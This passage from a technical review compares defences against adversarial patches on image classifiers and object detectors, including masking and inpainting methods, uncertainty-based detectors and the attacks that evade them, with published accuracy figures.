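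APEX's advantage over Jedi almost disappeared with printed patches. At a distance of three metres, AdvPatch fooled the object detector YOLOv3 in 23.38% of cases with no defence, 11.22% with PAD, 2.08% with Jedi and 1.86% with APEX. Wang and colleagues ran this test in a hallway, mostly with people in plain white shirts, so Jedi had the kind of uniform background on which it works best. The attack success rate against APEX rose to 6.28% with striped shirts and 6.97% with checked ones. Wang and colleagues don't give Jedi's results for those shirts.

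Disordered backgrounds remain a problem for APEX. When Wang and colleagues pasted AdvPatch into 1,529 paintings of people in abstract styles, APEX located 78.41% of the patches, but its false positive rate was 27.52%. Brushstrokes and patches have similar textures, and the object detector that proposes the boxes often failed to recognise the painted people.

### What these defences gain and lose by ignoring the classifier

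Jedi and PAD can run in front of any image model without retraining it or knowing its weights. They also avoid the main difficulty with prediction entropy. Because they don't use the model's output, a patch that produces 99% confidence in a wrong label is no harder for them to find than one that leaves the model undecided.

Locating patches by pixel entropy isn't necessarily faster than covering the image block by block. Zheng and colleagues measured about 3.4 seconds per image for Jedi and 32 seconds for PAD. On different hardware, Wang and colleagues measured two to three seconds for Jedi, four to six for PAD and seven to nine for APEX. To keep up with a camera that records ten frames per second, a defense would have to process each frame in a tenth of a second.

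The larger problem is that pixel statistics can't show whether a region affects the prediction. A concert poster, a patterned dress and an adversarial patch may all have the same image entropy, and a defence that repaints all three removes information the model could use along with the attack.

These defences can also miss a patch with few colours. A patch with eight colours has at most 3 bits of entropy and one with thirty-two has at most 5, both below the 5.8-bit threshold in the earlier example. Tarchoun and colleagues found that limiting entropy in this way made the patches they tried much less effective, but this doesn't prove that every effective patch needs high entropy.

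A defender could combine the two approaches by using pixel statistics to choose a few suspicious regions, then covering each one and checking whether the label changes. This would take only one extra run of the classifier per region.

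## Tests of masking and filling the suspected region

Once a defence has marked a suspected region, it can replace the pixels there with a uniform block, the average colour of many photographs, content inferred from the surroundings, or a reconstruction by a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. A defence can combine any of these replacements with any method of finding the region. None of the defences compared here uses prediction entropy. Jedi, the only one designed to find patches by entropy, uses image entropy. PAD uses mutual information and compression, and the others use trained patch finders, signals from inside the classifier, reconstruction errors or a language model.

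### Uniform blocks and the average colour

*Segment and Complete* blacks out the whole patch, on the reasoning that the attacker has already destroyed whatever was there. *DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence on ImageNet with a ConvNeXt classifier. Patches made with Brown and colleagues' method cut accuracy from 83.9% to 4.7%, and the defence raised it to 79.8%. On clean images, the defence lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 80.6%.

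Filling the suspected region with black can leave a block that itself looks like an object. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used the dataset's average colour instead. Classifiers usually subtract this average from every pixel before processing an image, so the filled region enters the network as zeros.

PatchZero finds the region with a segmentation network trained on patched images. Xu and colleagues tested it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with patches covering 2% of each image at random positions. They also filled the exact patch area to simulate perfect segmentation.

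| Attack on ImageNet | No defence | PatchZero | Exact mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| Masked PGD | 14.4% | 75.6% | 81.4% |
| Masked AutoPGD | 9.4% | 76.8% | 81.3% |
| Masked Carlini-Wagner | 49.6% | 74.2% | 81.4% |

When the mask is exact, filling it with a plain block of average colour restores nearly all the lost accuracy. The remaining gap of five to seven points comes from mistakes in finding the patch, and a more realistic fill would not close it.

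By contrast, when larger patches covered 9% of aerial and satellite photographs, most of the accuracy still lost after masking was due to the missing content, which a better fill might partly replace. The exact mask restored accuracy to about 87%, compared with 92.9% before the attack. PatchZero reached 87.5% and 85.0% against the two attacks tested.

### Moving the region to another image

Before removing anything, a defender can test whether the suspected region controls the prediction. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Jujutsu*, did this by pasting the region into other photographs:

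1. Compute a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the predicted label, and smooth it so that isolated pixels don't stand out.
2. Draw a box around the highest point. The standard box covers about 20% of the image.
3. Paste the contents of the box into two clean photographs that the attacker has not seen, in the part of each that matters least to its own label.
4. Report an attack only if both photographs now get the same label as the suspect image.

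When the box is pasted into a corner of a photograph of a dog, the classifier should label the photograph "toaster" if the box holds a toaster patch, but should usually still label it "dog" if the box holds part of a banana.

Chen and colleagues used universal patches covering 5% to 7% of the image. On ImageNet, the check caught between 93% and almost 100% of successful attacks and falsely flagged about 4% of clean images. Many false alarms came from boxes that held a whole object. For example, when the box contained a Chihuahua, the label for a photograph of a wading bird also changed to "Chihuahua".

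Pasting keeps the patch at full strength, while blending fades it. Chen and colleagues also ran STRIP, the blending test for planted triggers, on their patched ImageNet images. It detected only about 6% of them, because the patches stopped working when blended with another picture. Training on many backgrounds did not protect the patches enough to survive fading, which answers the question Gao and colleagues' experiments left open, at least for these patches.

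The check relies on the patch having a target label. An untargeted patch may cause one wrong label in the original photograph and another in the new one. When Chen and colleagues dropped the check to handle such patches, Jujutsu recovered 55% of the attacked images but changed the labels of 44% of clean ones. The most influential region of a clean photograph is often the object itself, so filling that region can erase what the classifier needs to identify.

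### Inpainting from the surroundings

After an alarm, Jujutsu uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to produce content that looks realistic beside the rest of the picture, to fill the box. If the label stays the same after filling, Jujutsu treats the alarm as false and keeps the original label. This second check reduced false alarms on ImageNet from about 4% to 1.7%. The remaining false alarms are clean images whose labels changed after filling, so the defence disrupts the classification of 1.7% of clean images.

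Chen and colleagues compared the GAN with masking alone, using the same boxes. The recovery rates in the table leave out photographs that the classifier mislabelled without a patch, so they can exceed its ordinary accuracy, which was 74% on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Masking alone | GAN inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| Place365 (types of scene) | 75.1% | 81.4% |
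| CelebA (identifying celebrities) | 48.1% | 64.6% |

The gain was small for objects and largest for faces, even though the GAN had no way to determine which celebrity's features to draw. Perhaps a plausible generic face interferes with classification less than a hole does.

Other studies also favour inpainting. *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal* (2023) masks regions with unusually large differences between neighbouring pixels. Adding inpainting improved its accuracy by 16% on a standard set of ten patches, where an answer counted as correct if the true label was among the top three.

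Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, trained a patch finder and an inpainting network together on German traffic signs. Patches covering 5% of the image, made separately for each picture, cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 97.4% to 2.4%. The defence raised it to 91.3% and lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points. But the defence was trained on the same kinds of attack it was tested on, and Chen and Wei found that it was much less effective against patches with different shapes or smoother edges.

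### Reconstruction by a diffusion model

DiffPAD uses one diffusion model both to find the patch and to replace it. It shrinks the image, has the model restore the lost detail, and compares the result with the original. The patch tends to change more than natural content does. DiffPAD estimates the patch's area from the size of the changes, then slides a square of that area over the image to find where the changes are densest. Finally, the diffusion model fills the square using the rest of the image as context.

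Fu and colleagues compared DiffPAD with Jedi and *Segment and Complete* on the same classifiers and attacks. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with patches made by Brown and colleagues' method. Swin-V2 is a vision transformer.

| Defence | Fill | ConvNeXt, clean | ConvNeXt, patched | Swin-V2, clean | Swin-V2, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 83.9% | 4.7% | 83.4% | 0.5% |
| *Segment and Complete* | Black | 80.6% | 79.8% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
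| Jedi | Nearby pixels | 82.2% | 80.3% | 81.3% | 79.5% |
| DiffPAD | Diffusion model | 82.3% | 82.3% | 81.7% | 82.1% |

All three restored most of the lost accuracy, with small differences between them. When DiffPAD masked the patch but skipped the final fill, accuracy on patched images fell by about two points on ConvNeXt. On Swin-V2, accuracy fell by 0.9 points for one attack and rose by 0.7 for another. Diffusion inpainting therefore gave only a modest gain in these tests. DiffPAD is also too slow for real-time use and assumes that a square can enclose the patch.

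*DisPatch* (2025) does not need to find the patch before repainting. It divides the image into a checkerboard and has a diffusion model regenerate half the squares in one pass and the other half in another. Each pass uses the remaining squares as context, so if the patch spans several squares, part of it stays in the model's input.

### Comparing fills under the same mask

Most comparisons are between defences that differ in both how they find the patch and how they fill it. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the method of finding the patch constant and changed only the fill. Its defence, SATED, uses a multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text, to find regions that don't belong in the scene. The Segment Anything Model outlines these regions, and a diffusion model guided by a text instruction fills them.

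The table shows mean average precision for detecting people with YOLOv8n, an object detector. OBJ is the printable patch from the earlier tests of PAD, and P1 to P3 are three other patches. The fill from surrounding pixels uses the Navier-Stokes algorithm, which extends colours and edges into the hole.

| Patch | No defence | Black | Surrounding pixels | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBJ | 56.7% | 89.9% | 88.8% | 91.4% |
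| P1 | 68.5% | 83.8% | 79.6% | 90.6% |
| P2 | 50.9% | 79.3% | 87.1% | 92.6% |
| P3 | 51.8% | 79.6% | 84.6% | 91.8% |

The diffusion model did best in every case, scoring up to 13 points higher than a black fill. Simple inpainting did better than black for two patches and worse for the other two, so using the surroundings to fill the region does not always help.

The gains are larger here, probably because of where the patches were placed. Patches that hide people usually sit on the person, so removing one leaves a hole in the object the model must recognise. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the patches were placed at random and often covered only background.

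### Masks that are too small or too large

A mask that is too small leaves part of the patch in place, and that part may still change the model's prediction. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) varied how much of the image its defence blurred. The defence identified the two internal patterns, or "concepts", that contributed most to a ResNet-50's prediction and blurred the pixels where each was strongest. The test used ImageNette and patches covering 2% of the image.

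| Pixels blurred for each concept | Clean accuracy | Successful attacks corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 57.2% |
| 3% | 98.8% | 88.0% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 95.6% | 97.0% |

Going from 1% to 5% corrected far more attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. Going from 5% to 10% lowered it by over two more points, with little benefit. A classifier can probably lose more of the image without making a mistake when it has only ten classes to tell apart than when it has all of ImageNet's.

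Even a few leftover pixels may matter. When Xu and colleagues attacked PatchZero's patch detector as well as the classifier, the share of patch pixels it found fell only from 99.8% to 98.8%, but accuracy on the aerial photographs fell from 85.0% to 76.4%. They suspect that uncovered pixels at the patch borders caused the drop in accuracy. But the averages would look the same if the detector had missed a few patches completely. The patches also differed between the two attacks, which could also have affected accuracy.

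PatchZero enlarges its mask by a few pixels to cover the patch's border, which also masks some of the background. Adding five pixels on each side of a 50-by-50-pixel patch increases the masked area by 44%.

Leftover patch pixels can also spoil inpainting. When Chen and colleagues masked only a random quarter of the pixels in the box, masking alone recovered 58% of the ImageNet images. Inpainting with the GAN recovered only 42%, because the GAN used the remaining patch pixels as context.

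A mask that is too large hides the object. Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the size of Jujutsu's box on ImageNet.

| Share of image in the box | Attacks detected | Recovery rate | Clean images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 91.9% | 81.9% | 0.1% |
| 16% | 94.9% | 80.9% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 97.7% | 78.7% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 98.9% | 70.4% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 99.1% | 63.1% | 7.8% |

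Larger boxes caught more attacks but recovered fewer images, because the GAN had to generate more of the picture. A test with a printed patch beside a phone gave a similar result. With a box covering about 40% of the image, filling half its pixels recovered 95% of the frames, and filling all of them recovered 82%. Printing and photographing the patch had weakened it enough that half of it was too little for the attack to work.

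Even an exact mask can't help much when the patch lies on the main object. Xu and colleagues list this as a common cause of failure, along with missed patches and leftover pixels.

### Damage that clean scores miss

Many defences remove parts of the image outside the patch. Jing and colleagues measured this in 2026 on photographs of people. They calculated the share of masked pixels that lay outside the patch and the share of images with noticeable false removal, meaning that the wrongly masked pixels numbered more than 10% of the correctly masked ones. They counted a patch as found if the mask covered at least half of it.

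The table gives the results for Flower, a naturalistic patch that looks like flowers. NutNet is the defence that searches for regions a network reconstructs badly.

| Defence | Patches found | Masked pixels outside the patch | Images with noticeable false removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Segment and Complete* | 4.1% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| Jedi | 5.2% | 80.1% | 14.6% |
| PAD | 55.2% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| NutNet | 85.4% | 63.6% | 99.7% |
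| SATED | 84.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

PAD and NutNet found many patches but also removed faces and shop windows. Jedi damaged a low share of images, but it must have left most of them almost untouched, because even one wrong pixel counts as noticeable false removal when a mask misses the patch completely. This result therefore doesn't show that Jedi was accurate, and when it did mask something, it usually masked the wrong area.

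Ordinary scores on clean images don't show this damage. With the object detector Faster R-CNN, average precision was 97.1% without a defence and 97.0% with either PAD or NutNet. Average precision here measures only how well the model finds people, and a person with a blacked-out face still counts as found. The damage would matter if someone later needed to see the face, or if the same image went to a model that reads signs.

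Jing and colleagues designed these measures alongside SATED, which has the best results on most of them. They also counted false removal only on patched images. A defence that masks shop windows beside a patch will probably also mask them when there is no patch, but its false removal rate on clean images could differ.

*RECLAIM* (2026) uses feedback from a robot's control model to choose how to treat suspected regions. Under attack, the robot's success rate was zero without a defence, 37.5% with grey fill alone, 40.8% with a faster version of PAD and 52.9% with RECLAIM. With no attack, RECLAIM lowered the average success rate by only 1.25 points, because a rise from 75% to 80% on three sets of tasks offset most of a fall from 50% to 30% on the longest tasks, where small errors in repairing the images may accumulate.

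### Repairing only after an alarm

Saliuitl, a defence by Byrd Victorica and colleagues, repairs an image only if it first detects an attack. To detect one, it marks the cells in the output of an early classifier layer that exceed each of 20 thresholds. A small network then processes how the number and grouping of marked cells change as the threshold rises.

If this network raises an alarm, Saliuitl inpaints the regions with the strongest activity and runs the classifier again. It keeps lowering the activity threshold and filling more of the image until the label changes or the fill would cover half the picture.

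An alarm does not mean that an attack is likely. Suppose that 1 image in 1,000 has a patch, and that the detector catches 90% of patched images and falsely flags 5% of clean ones. The share of flagged images that really have a patch is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.90}{0.001 \times 0.90 + 0.999 \times 0.05} = 1.8\% .$$

In 100,000 images, the detector flags 90 of the 100 patched images and 4,995 clean ones. If the repair restores the correct label on 80% of the flagged patched images, it corrects 72 errors. It causes more errors than it corrects if it makes the classifier mislabel more than 1.4% of the flagged clean images. Repairing every image, flagged or not, would correct 80 errors, but newly mislabeling just 0.08% of the clean images would cancel that benefit.

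This calculation assumes that the detector's error rates are the same in use as in testing, that the model labels every clean image correctly before repair, and that all errors are equally serious. It also assumes that repair is no more likely to spoil a flagged clean image than any other clean image. It may be more likely to, since a detector that responds to influential regions will often flag the object itself.

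Byrd Victorica and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off on ImageNet with one untargeted patch per image. The lost prediction rate is the share of clean images, all correctly labelled at first, that the model mislabels after a defence is applied. The last two columns apply the measured rates to 100,000 images, 100 of them successfully attacked.

| Defence | Recovery rate | Lost prediction rate | Errors corrected | Errors caused |
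|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliuitl | 88.7% | 0.7% | 89 | 709 |
| NutNet | 90.9% | 6.8% | 91 | 6,803 |
| Jedi | 81.0% | 9.9% | 81 | 9,890 |
| PAD | 88.4% | 20.7% | 88 | 20,709 |

Saliuitl caused far less damage than the other defences at a similar recovery rate. Some of this advantage may come from how it locates patches rather than from acting only after an alarm. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also chose each defence's best settings for each attack, which a defender could not do in advance.

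Even so, Saliuitl would cause about eight errors for each one it corrected. It would reduce total harm only if an error caused by an attacker were at least eight times as harmful as an ordinary one, which is plausible for a stop sign but less so for a photo album. Jedi would cause about 120 errors for each one it corrected. On the small CIFAR-10 images, where Saliuitl's lost prediction rate was 0.08%, it would correct 97 errors and cause 80.

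## Attacks that lower a model's reported uncertainty

A defense that repairs only the images its detector flags cannot protect a model from attacked images that the detector misses. An attacker who can lower the model's uncertainty can evade a detector that flags high uncertainty. Most of the evidence that attackers can do this comes from faint perturbations of the whole image, which does not establish that patches can do the same.

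### The dropout detector and its bypass

Feinman and colleagues proposed one of the first detectors of this kind in 2017. It runs a network many times with dropout and measures how much the outputs vary. If $F_r(x)$ is the list of class probabilities on run $r$ of $L$, the uncertainty is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\lVert F_r(x)\rVert^2 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\right\rVert^2 ,$$

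where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared probabilities. If every run gives the same output, $U$ is zero. If 29 of 30 runs give "cat" with certainty and one gives "dog", $U$ is 0.064. The detector flags images with high values.

Carlini and Wagner tested the detector in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. On handwritten digits from MNIST, with a threshold of 0.02, it caught 96% of the images altered by two fairly weak attacks, FGSM and JSMA, at a false positive rate below 1%. Against a stronger attack of their own, it caught only 75% of the digits but 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, repeat the 96% figure but attribute it to CIFAR-10. They also reverse the threshold, writing that the detector rejects images with variance below 0.02 rather than above it.

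Carlini and Wagner then attacked the detector directly. Their first attempt failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. In their second, they searched for a change to each image that would produce the wrong label whichever units dropout switched off. This succeeded 98% of the time.

This required larger perturbations. On the digits, the average distance from the original image rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible. Ledda and colleagues are therefore right to call the perturbation notably large compared with an ordinary attack, but not in terms of what a person sees. Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors and considered dropout the only one they had not completely broken.

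A short calculation shows why consistent, confident errors escape. The squared probabilities in any one output add up to at most 1, so

$$U(x) \le 1 - \bar{p}^{\,2},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the top probability in the averaged output. If $\bar{p}$ is 0.99, $U$ cannot exceed 0.0199, which is just below the threshold. An attacker who makes the average output 99% confident in a wrong label evades the detector without ever computing $U$.

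Feinman and colleagues found some evidence that attacks can lower a model's reported uncertainty. When they stopped BIM, a many-step attack, as soon as the label changed, 83.4% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images had higher uncertainty than the originals. When they let the attack run well past that point, only 4.0% did. They relied on their distance measure to catch attacked images whose uncertainty had not risen.

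### Confident and apparently certain errors

In *How Wrong Am I?* (2017), Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues found that even simple uncertainty thresholds rejected attacked images in many settings. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018), they describe the High-Confidence Low-Uncertainty attack, which they designed to get past such thresholds. Its goal is the smallest change to an image that gives a wrong label with over 95% confidence while keeping uncertainty no higher than for the original image.

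They attacked Gaussian process classifiers, which base predictions on similarity to training examples and report less certainty where examples are scarce. The attack always produced the wrong label, although confidence often stopped just short of the goal, at about 94.8%. Keeping uncertainty low required only slightly larger changes to the input. For telling a 3 from an 8, the average size of the change rose from 0.029 to 0.030.

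The altered images also fooled Bayesian neural networks, which use a range of possible weights instead of one fixed set. Although the attack had not targeted these networks, they often gave the wrong label with high confidence and low uncertainty. But the tasks were very small, with two classes each and 750 training examples for the Gaussian process.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested larger Bayesian networks and re-examined Smith and Gal's experiment, in which mutual information had detected attacks that prediction entropy missed. They found several errors in the code, including faulty cropping of the noisy comparison images. After they corrected these, neither measure did better than guessing. Smith and Gal's AUC of 0.73 is therefore poor evidence for using mutual information as a detector, though the equations relating the two measures still hold.

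In their own tests, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, discarded the most uncertain predictions, and measured accuracy on the rest. They averaged this accuracy over cut-offs from 0% to 99%. An ideal detector would score 87.5%, random rejection would score 50%, and a detector that always discarded clean images first would score 12.5%. The table includes networks built with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but nearly exact way of sampling weights that is practical only for small networks.

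| Network and data | One-step attack (FGSM) | Many-step attack on the label (PGD) | Attack on label and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, MNIST | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| HMC, Fashion MNIST | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Dropout, MNIST | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |

The ordinary many-step attack had already made the dropout networks more certain about attacked images than about clean ones, so adding low uncertainty as an explicit goal made little difference. Only HMC on the digits stayed above 50%.

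### Attacking uncertainty whatever the label

An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing its predicted label. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made ImageNet classifiers less confident when they were right and more confident when they were wrong. Very small perturbations were enough, because no image had to cross a decision boundary. Under the strongest perturbation they tried on EfficientNet, about 20% of its most confident predictions were wrong. But the attacker needs to know each image's true label to decide whether to raise or lower the model's confidence.

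Ledda and colleagues dropped that requirement. In their threat model, the attacker wants to distort the uncertainty estimate whether or not the prediction is correct. No single image has a "true" uncertainty, so they define an attack as successful if uncertainty no longer reflects the chance of error. An overconfidence attack lowers uncertainty, which could lead a doctor to accept a doubtful diagnosis from a model. An underconfidence attack raises it and burdens the doctor with unnecessary checks. They tested only overconfidence attacks.

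Lowering a model's reported uncertainty is easier than evading a patch detector, because someone placing a patch also needs the model to predict the wrong label.

Ledda and colleagues compared several attack objectives on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 levels. Against dropout, the most effective objective pushed all versions of the network further towards the class they already predicted. This lowered entropy and variance without reducing accuracy, and worked better than minimising variance directly.

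When the attack instead pushed the versions towards a wrong class, uncertainty first rose as the prediction crossed the decision boundary, then fell as the versions converged on the new label. An attack that stops at the first error, as DeepFool does, therefore leaves the model uncertain about the image.

### Ensembles and distance to known classes

Ledda and colleagues found that ensembles, which combine separately trained networks, were the easiest to manipulate, even though they usually give better uncertainty estimates than dropout. Both methods started with similar variance, but at the largest perturbation it fell to around one millionth among five networks in an ensemble, compared with around one ten-thousandth for networks trained with dropout.

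Schweighofer and colleagues found that averaging ten networks weakened an attack, but their attacker targeted only one of the ten. They note that attacking the average is possible but takes more computation. Ledda and colleagues attacked all five networks in their ensemble at once. They suggest that a larger ensemble might resist better, though it would also take more computation.

They then mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not learned. Without an attack, rejecting the most uncertain predictions removed mainly the unfamiliar images. As the attack perturbed the unfamiliar images more strongly, the methods began to reject the familiar ones first.

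Some methods, such as Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), need only one run of the model. DUQ measures uncertainty as the distance from an image's internal features to the nearest class's typical point. An attacker can therefore change the label and lower the uncertainty together by moving the features towards a wrong class's point. Small changes to unfamiliar images quickly made DUQ's estimates less useful. Larger changes did not reduce accuracy to zero, perhaps because unfamiliar images are hard to move very close to any known class.

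### Uncertainty at the edges of objects

In segmentation, minimising the variance was less effective along object outlines. Ledda and colleagues suggest that high uncertainty is hard to avoid there because the network has to switch abruptly from one class to another.

The attack avoided this problem by pushing every pixel towards the most common class in the picture, usually the background. This removed both the objects and their outlines, and lowered entropy and variance across the image. A similar attack that aimed for wrong labels changed a large area but did not lower uncertainty as much. The published evidence is two example images, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how often.

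Untargeted I-FGSM lowered average entropy in a similar way in Maag and Fischer's tests, by leaving only a few large areas.

### Later tests and possible defences

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, tested 23 classifiers trained on attacked images. Such training generally makes a model less confident, so an attacker must lower its uncertainty by more. In one test, they used entropy to separate CIFAR-10 images from images of ten unfamiliar classes. Attacking the unfamiliar images lowered the AUC from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of six classifiers, and from 0.84 to 0.35, worse than guessing, for the sixth. Adversarial training thus limited most of the attacks but did not stop them. Because it also makes models less confident on clean images, it could cause false alarms in a detector that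 flags high entropy.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, trained a small Bayesian network on digits and then tested it on letters. Their attacks could raise the network's entropy on digits and lower it on letters, but lowering it was harder. This matters for patches because an attacker has to lower entropy to evade a detector that flags high entropy. The result may not carry over, though, because the letters had no correct label among the ten digits, whereas an attacked photograph usually has a correct label among the model's classes.

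Attacks can also make large modern models more certain without being designed to. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, studied CLIP, a model that labels images by comparing them with written descriptions. Ordinary attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its full range could make CLIP less uncertain about attacked CIFAR-10 images than about clean ones, and the same trend appeared on several other datasets. Lu and colleagues retrained the model on attacked images so that attacks would raise its uncertainty instead.

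The way a classifier is trained may also affect how easily an attack can lower its entropy. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that a classifier trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, kept higher entropy under attack than conventionally or adversarially trained ones. The paper suggests that its gradients are small and change direction, so each step of an attack achieves less. This may only make confident errors harder to find, without eliminating them, so an attack that doesn't depend on the model's own gradients would be a stronger test. Ledda and colleagues marked their result for one apparently robust classifier as unreliable for a similar reason.

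### From whole images to patches

Some of these conclusions also apply to patches. The limit on $U$ does, because it depends only on the model's outputs. Errors also don't have to come with high uncertainty, and a patch attacker with access to the model can optimise for low uncertainty as well as for an error. The whole-image experiments cannot show how often a patch of a given size would achieve both.

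A patch can also change an image more than a whole-image attack with a small per-pixel limit can. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a whole-image attack limited to 8 of 255 levels can move a 224-by-224 colour image a distance of at most 12.2. A 50-by-50 patch on a mid-grey background can move it up to 43.3, because the patch's pixels can become fully black or white. Carlini and Wagner needed a fivefold larger perturbation for evasion on CIFAR-10, but that increase alone would therefore not rule out a patch, which is visible anyway.

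A patch attacker can change only a limited area. A whole-image attack can weaken the evidence for the true label everywhere, but a patch leaves the pixels outside it unchanged. If a banana is in plain view, the patch has to outweigh the evidence from the banana. Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker did this in one photograph, which the classifier labeled a toaster with 99% confidence. That shows the attack is possible, but one photograph isn't enough to estimate how often it succeeds.

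A universal patch must also keep uncertainty low in every scene. Suppose it gives its target label 99.9% probability in half of the scenes and 80% in the other half. Its average confidence is about 90%, but a detector that flags entropy above 0.5 bits would catch every scene in the second half. Changes of viewpoint make evasion harder. If a patch escapes detection in 95% of video frames, and the frames are independent, it has only a 36% chance of escaping in twenty frames in a row. Real frames resemble one another, so the true chance could be quite different.

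Training a patch on many scenes could raise or lower the model's reported uncertainty. A patch that works across backgrounds may also work across the versions of the model that dropout creates, which would keep their disagreement low. But Braunegg and colleagues' printed patches produced high dropout uncertainty on an object detector they weren't made for. Those patches were not optimised for low uncertainty, so they don't show how well patches optimised for it would work. Only experiments with such patches can settle this question, and the question of whether ensembles are easier to fool than dropout.

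Segmentation may be harder for the attacker. Ledda and colleagues lowered uncertainty at object edges by making the model label the whole scene as one class, which a small patch may not be able to do. Maag and Fischer also saw uncertainty rise along the edges of their patches. But a detector that averages entropy over the image might miss a patch that raises uncertainty at its own border but lowers it elsewhere, for instance by erasing a row of parked cars from the segmentation.

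Flagging unusually low uncertainty as well would not prevent evasion, because an attacker can choose values in between, as Ledda and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper. Experiments would also have to test whether a small patch can keep its uncertainty within the range typical of clean images across many scenes.

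## Tests of patches built to escape the detector

An attacker who knows about a patch detector needs a patch that escapes the detector and still fools the model. To beat the defence in *STRAP-ViT*, for example, a patch needs statistics like those of clean fragments of the image and must keep working after the defence applies its random transformations. These two requirements can conflict, so a low detection rate doesn't by itself mean that a defence has failed.

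If a patch fools the undefended model on a share $e$ of images, and the defence fails to correct a share $m$ of those errors, then errors remain on a share $e \times m$ of all images. A patch that fools the undefended model on 80% of images and gets past the defence on a tenth of those causes errors on 8% of all images. A patch that fools the model on only 10% of images but always gets past the defence causes errors on 10%. The two patches do nearly the same damage, although the defence corrects 90% of the first patch's errors and none of the second's.

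### Limiting the entropy of a patch

Jedi detects patches by their high image entropy, so Tarchoun and colleagues tried to make patches with low entropy. They optimised patches for the Pascal VOC 2007 classification task and reduced the number of colours whenever a patch's entropy exceeded a limit, which was 7 bits in one test and 5 in another.

Jedi located fewer of these patches and corrected fewer of the errors they caused. But the patches were also much weaker, with an attack success rate of 8%, compared with 64% for patches made without the limit.

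The low-entropy patch gained the attacker nothing overall. With Jedi in place, an ordinary patch on this dataset lowers accuracy by about 5.8 percentage points from the original 72.17%. If Jedi always misses the low-entropy patch, and the patch makes the model mislabel 8% of the images it would otherwise label correctly, the loss is also about 5.8 points.

Tarchoun and colleagues take the result to suggest that effective patches may need high entropy, because they have to pack a lot of information into a small area. They acknowledge that their evidence is experimental and call for a theoretical analysis to prove the claim.

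A failed search for an effective low-entropy patch does not prove that none exists. A 50-by-50 greyscale patch restricted to 32 grey levels has an entropy of at most 5 bits, and there are $32^{2500}$ such patches, too many to test them all. Gradients guide the search, but each change of colours made to keep the patch within the entropy limit can undo earlier progress. A search that handled the limit differently might find a better patch.

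The argument about information also has a gap, because Tarchoun and colleagues don't calculate how many bits a patch needs to fool a classifier. Even a black-and-white patch, with at most 1 bit of entropy per pixel, can hold 2,500 bits.

Some patterns with few colours do work, at least when they are large. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested AdvCaT, a clothing pattern limited to four camouflage colours. Four flat colours have an entropy of at most 2 bits, although light and shade add more once someone wears the clothes. On computer-rendered pictures of people in these clothes, the object detector Faster R-CNN had an average precision of only 39.59%, even after training on attacked images. Adding Jedi raised this to 40.65%. The pattern covers whole garments, so the result doesn't refute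 Tarchoun and colleagues' idea for small patches.

A second experiment suggests that the kind of pattern a patch needs depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues' own defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), blurs areas with unusually strong contrast at several scales. To evade it, they limited a patch to a narrow band of muted colours, about a sixth of the full range. With ASD in front of an ordinary Faster R-CNN, the muted patch was more effective than one without the limit, lowering average precision to 58.78% rather than 71.68%. When they instead used the Faster R-CNN trained on attacked images, the muted patch left average precision at 92.71%, because that training makes a model resistant to faint patterns.

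Zhang and colleagues measured contrast rather than entropy, but the same may be true of entropy. If so, a patch might need high entropy to fool one model but not to fool another.

### Naturalistic patches

Tarchoun and colleagues also tested naturalistic patches that a generative network made to look like real objects. These patches fooled the classifiers at most 8% of the time, so the published results for them cover only object detectors.

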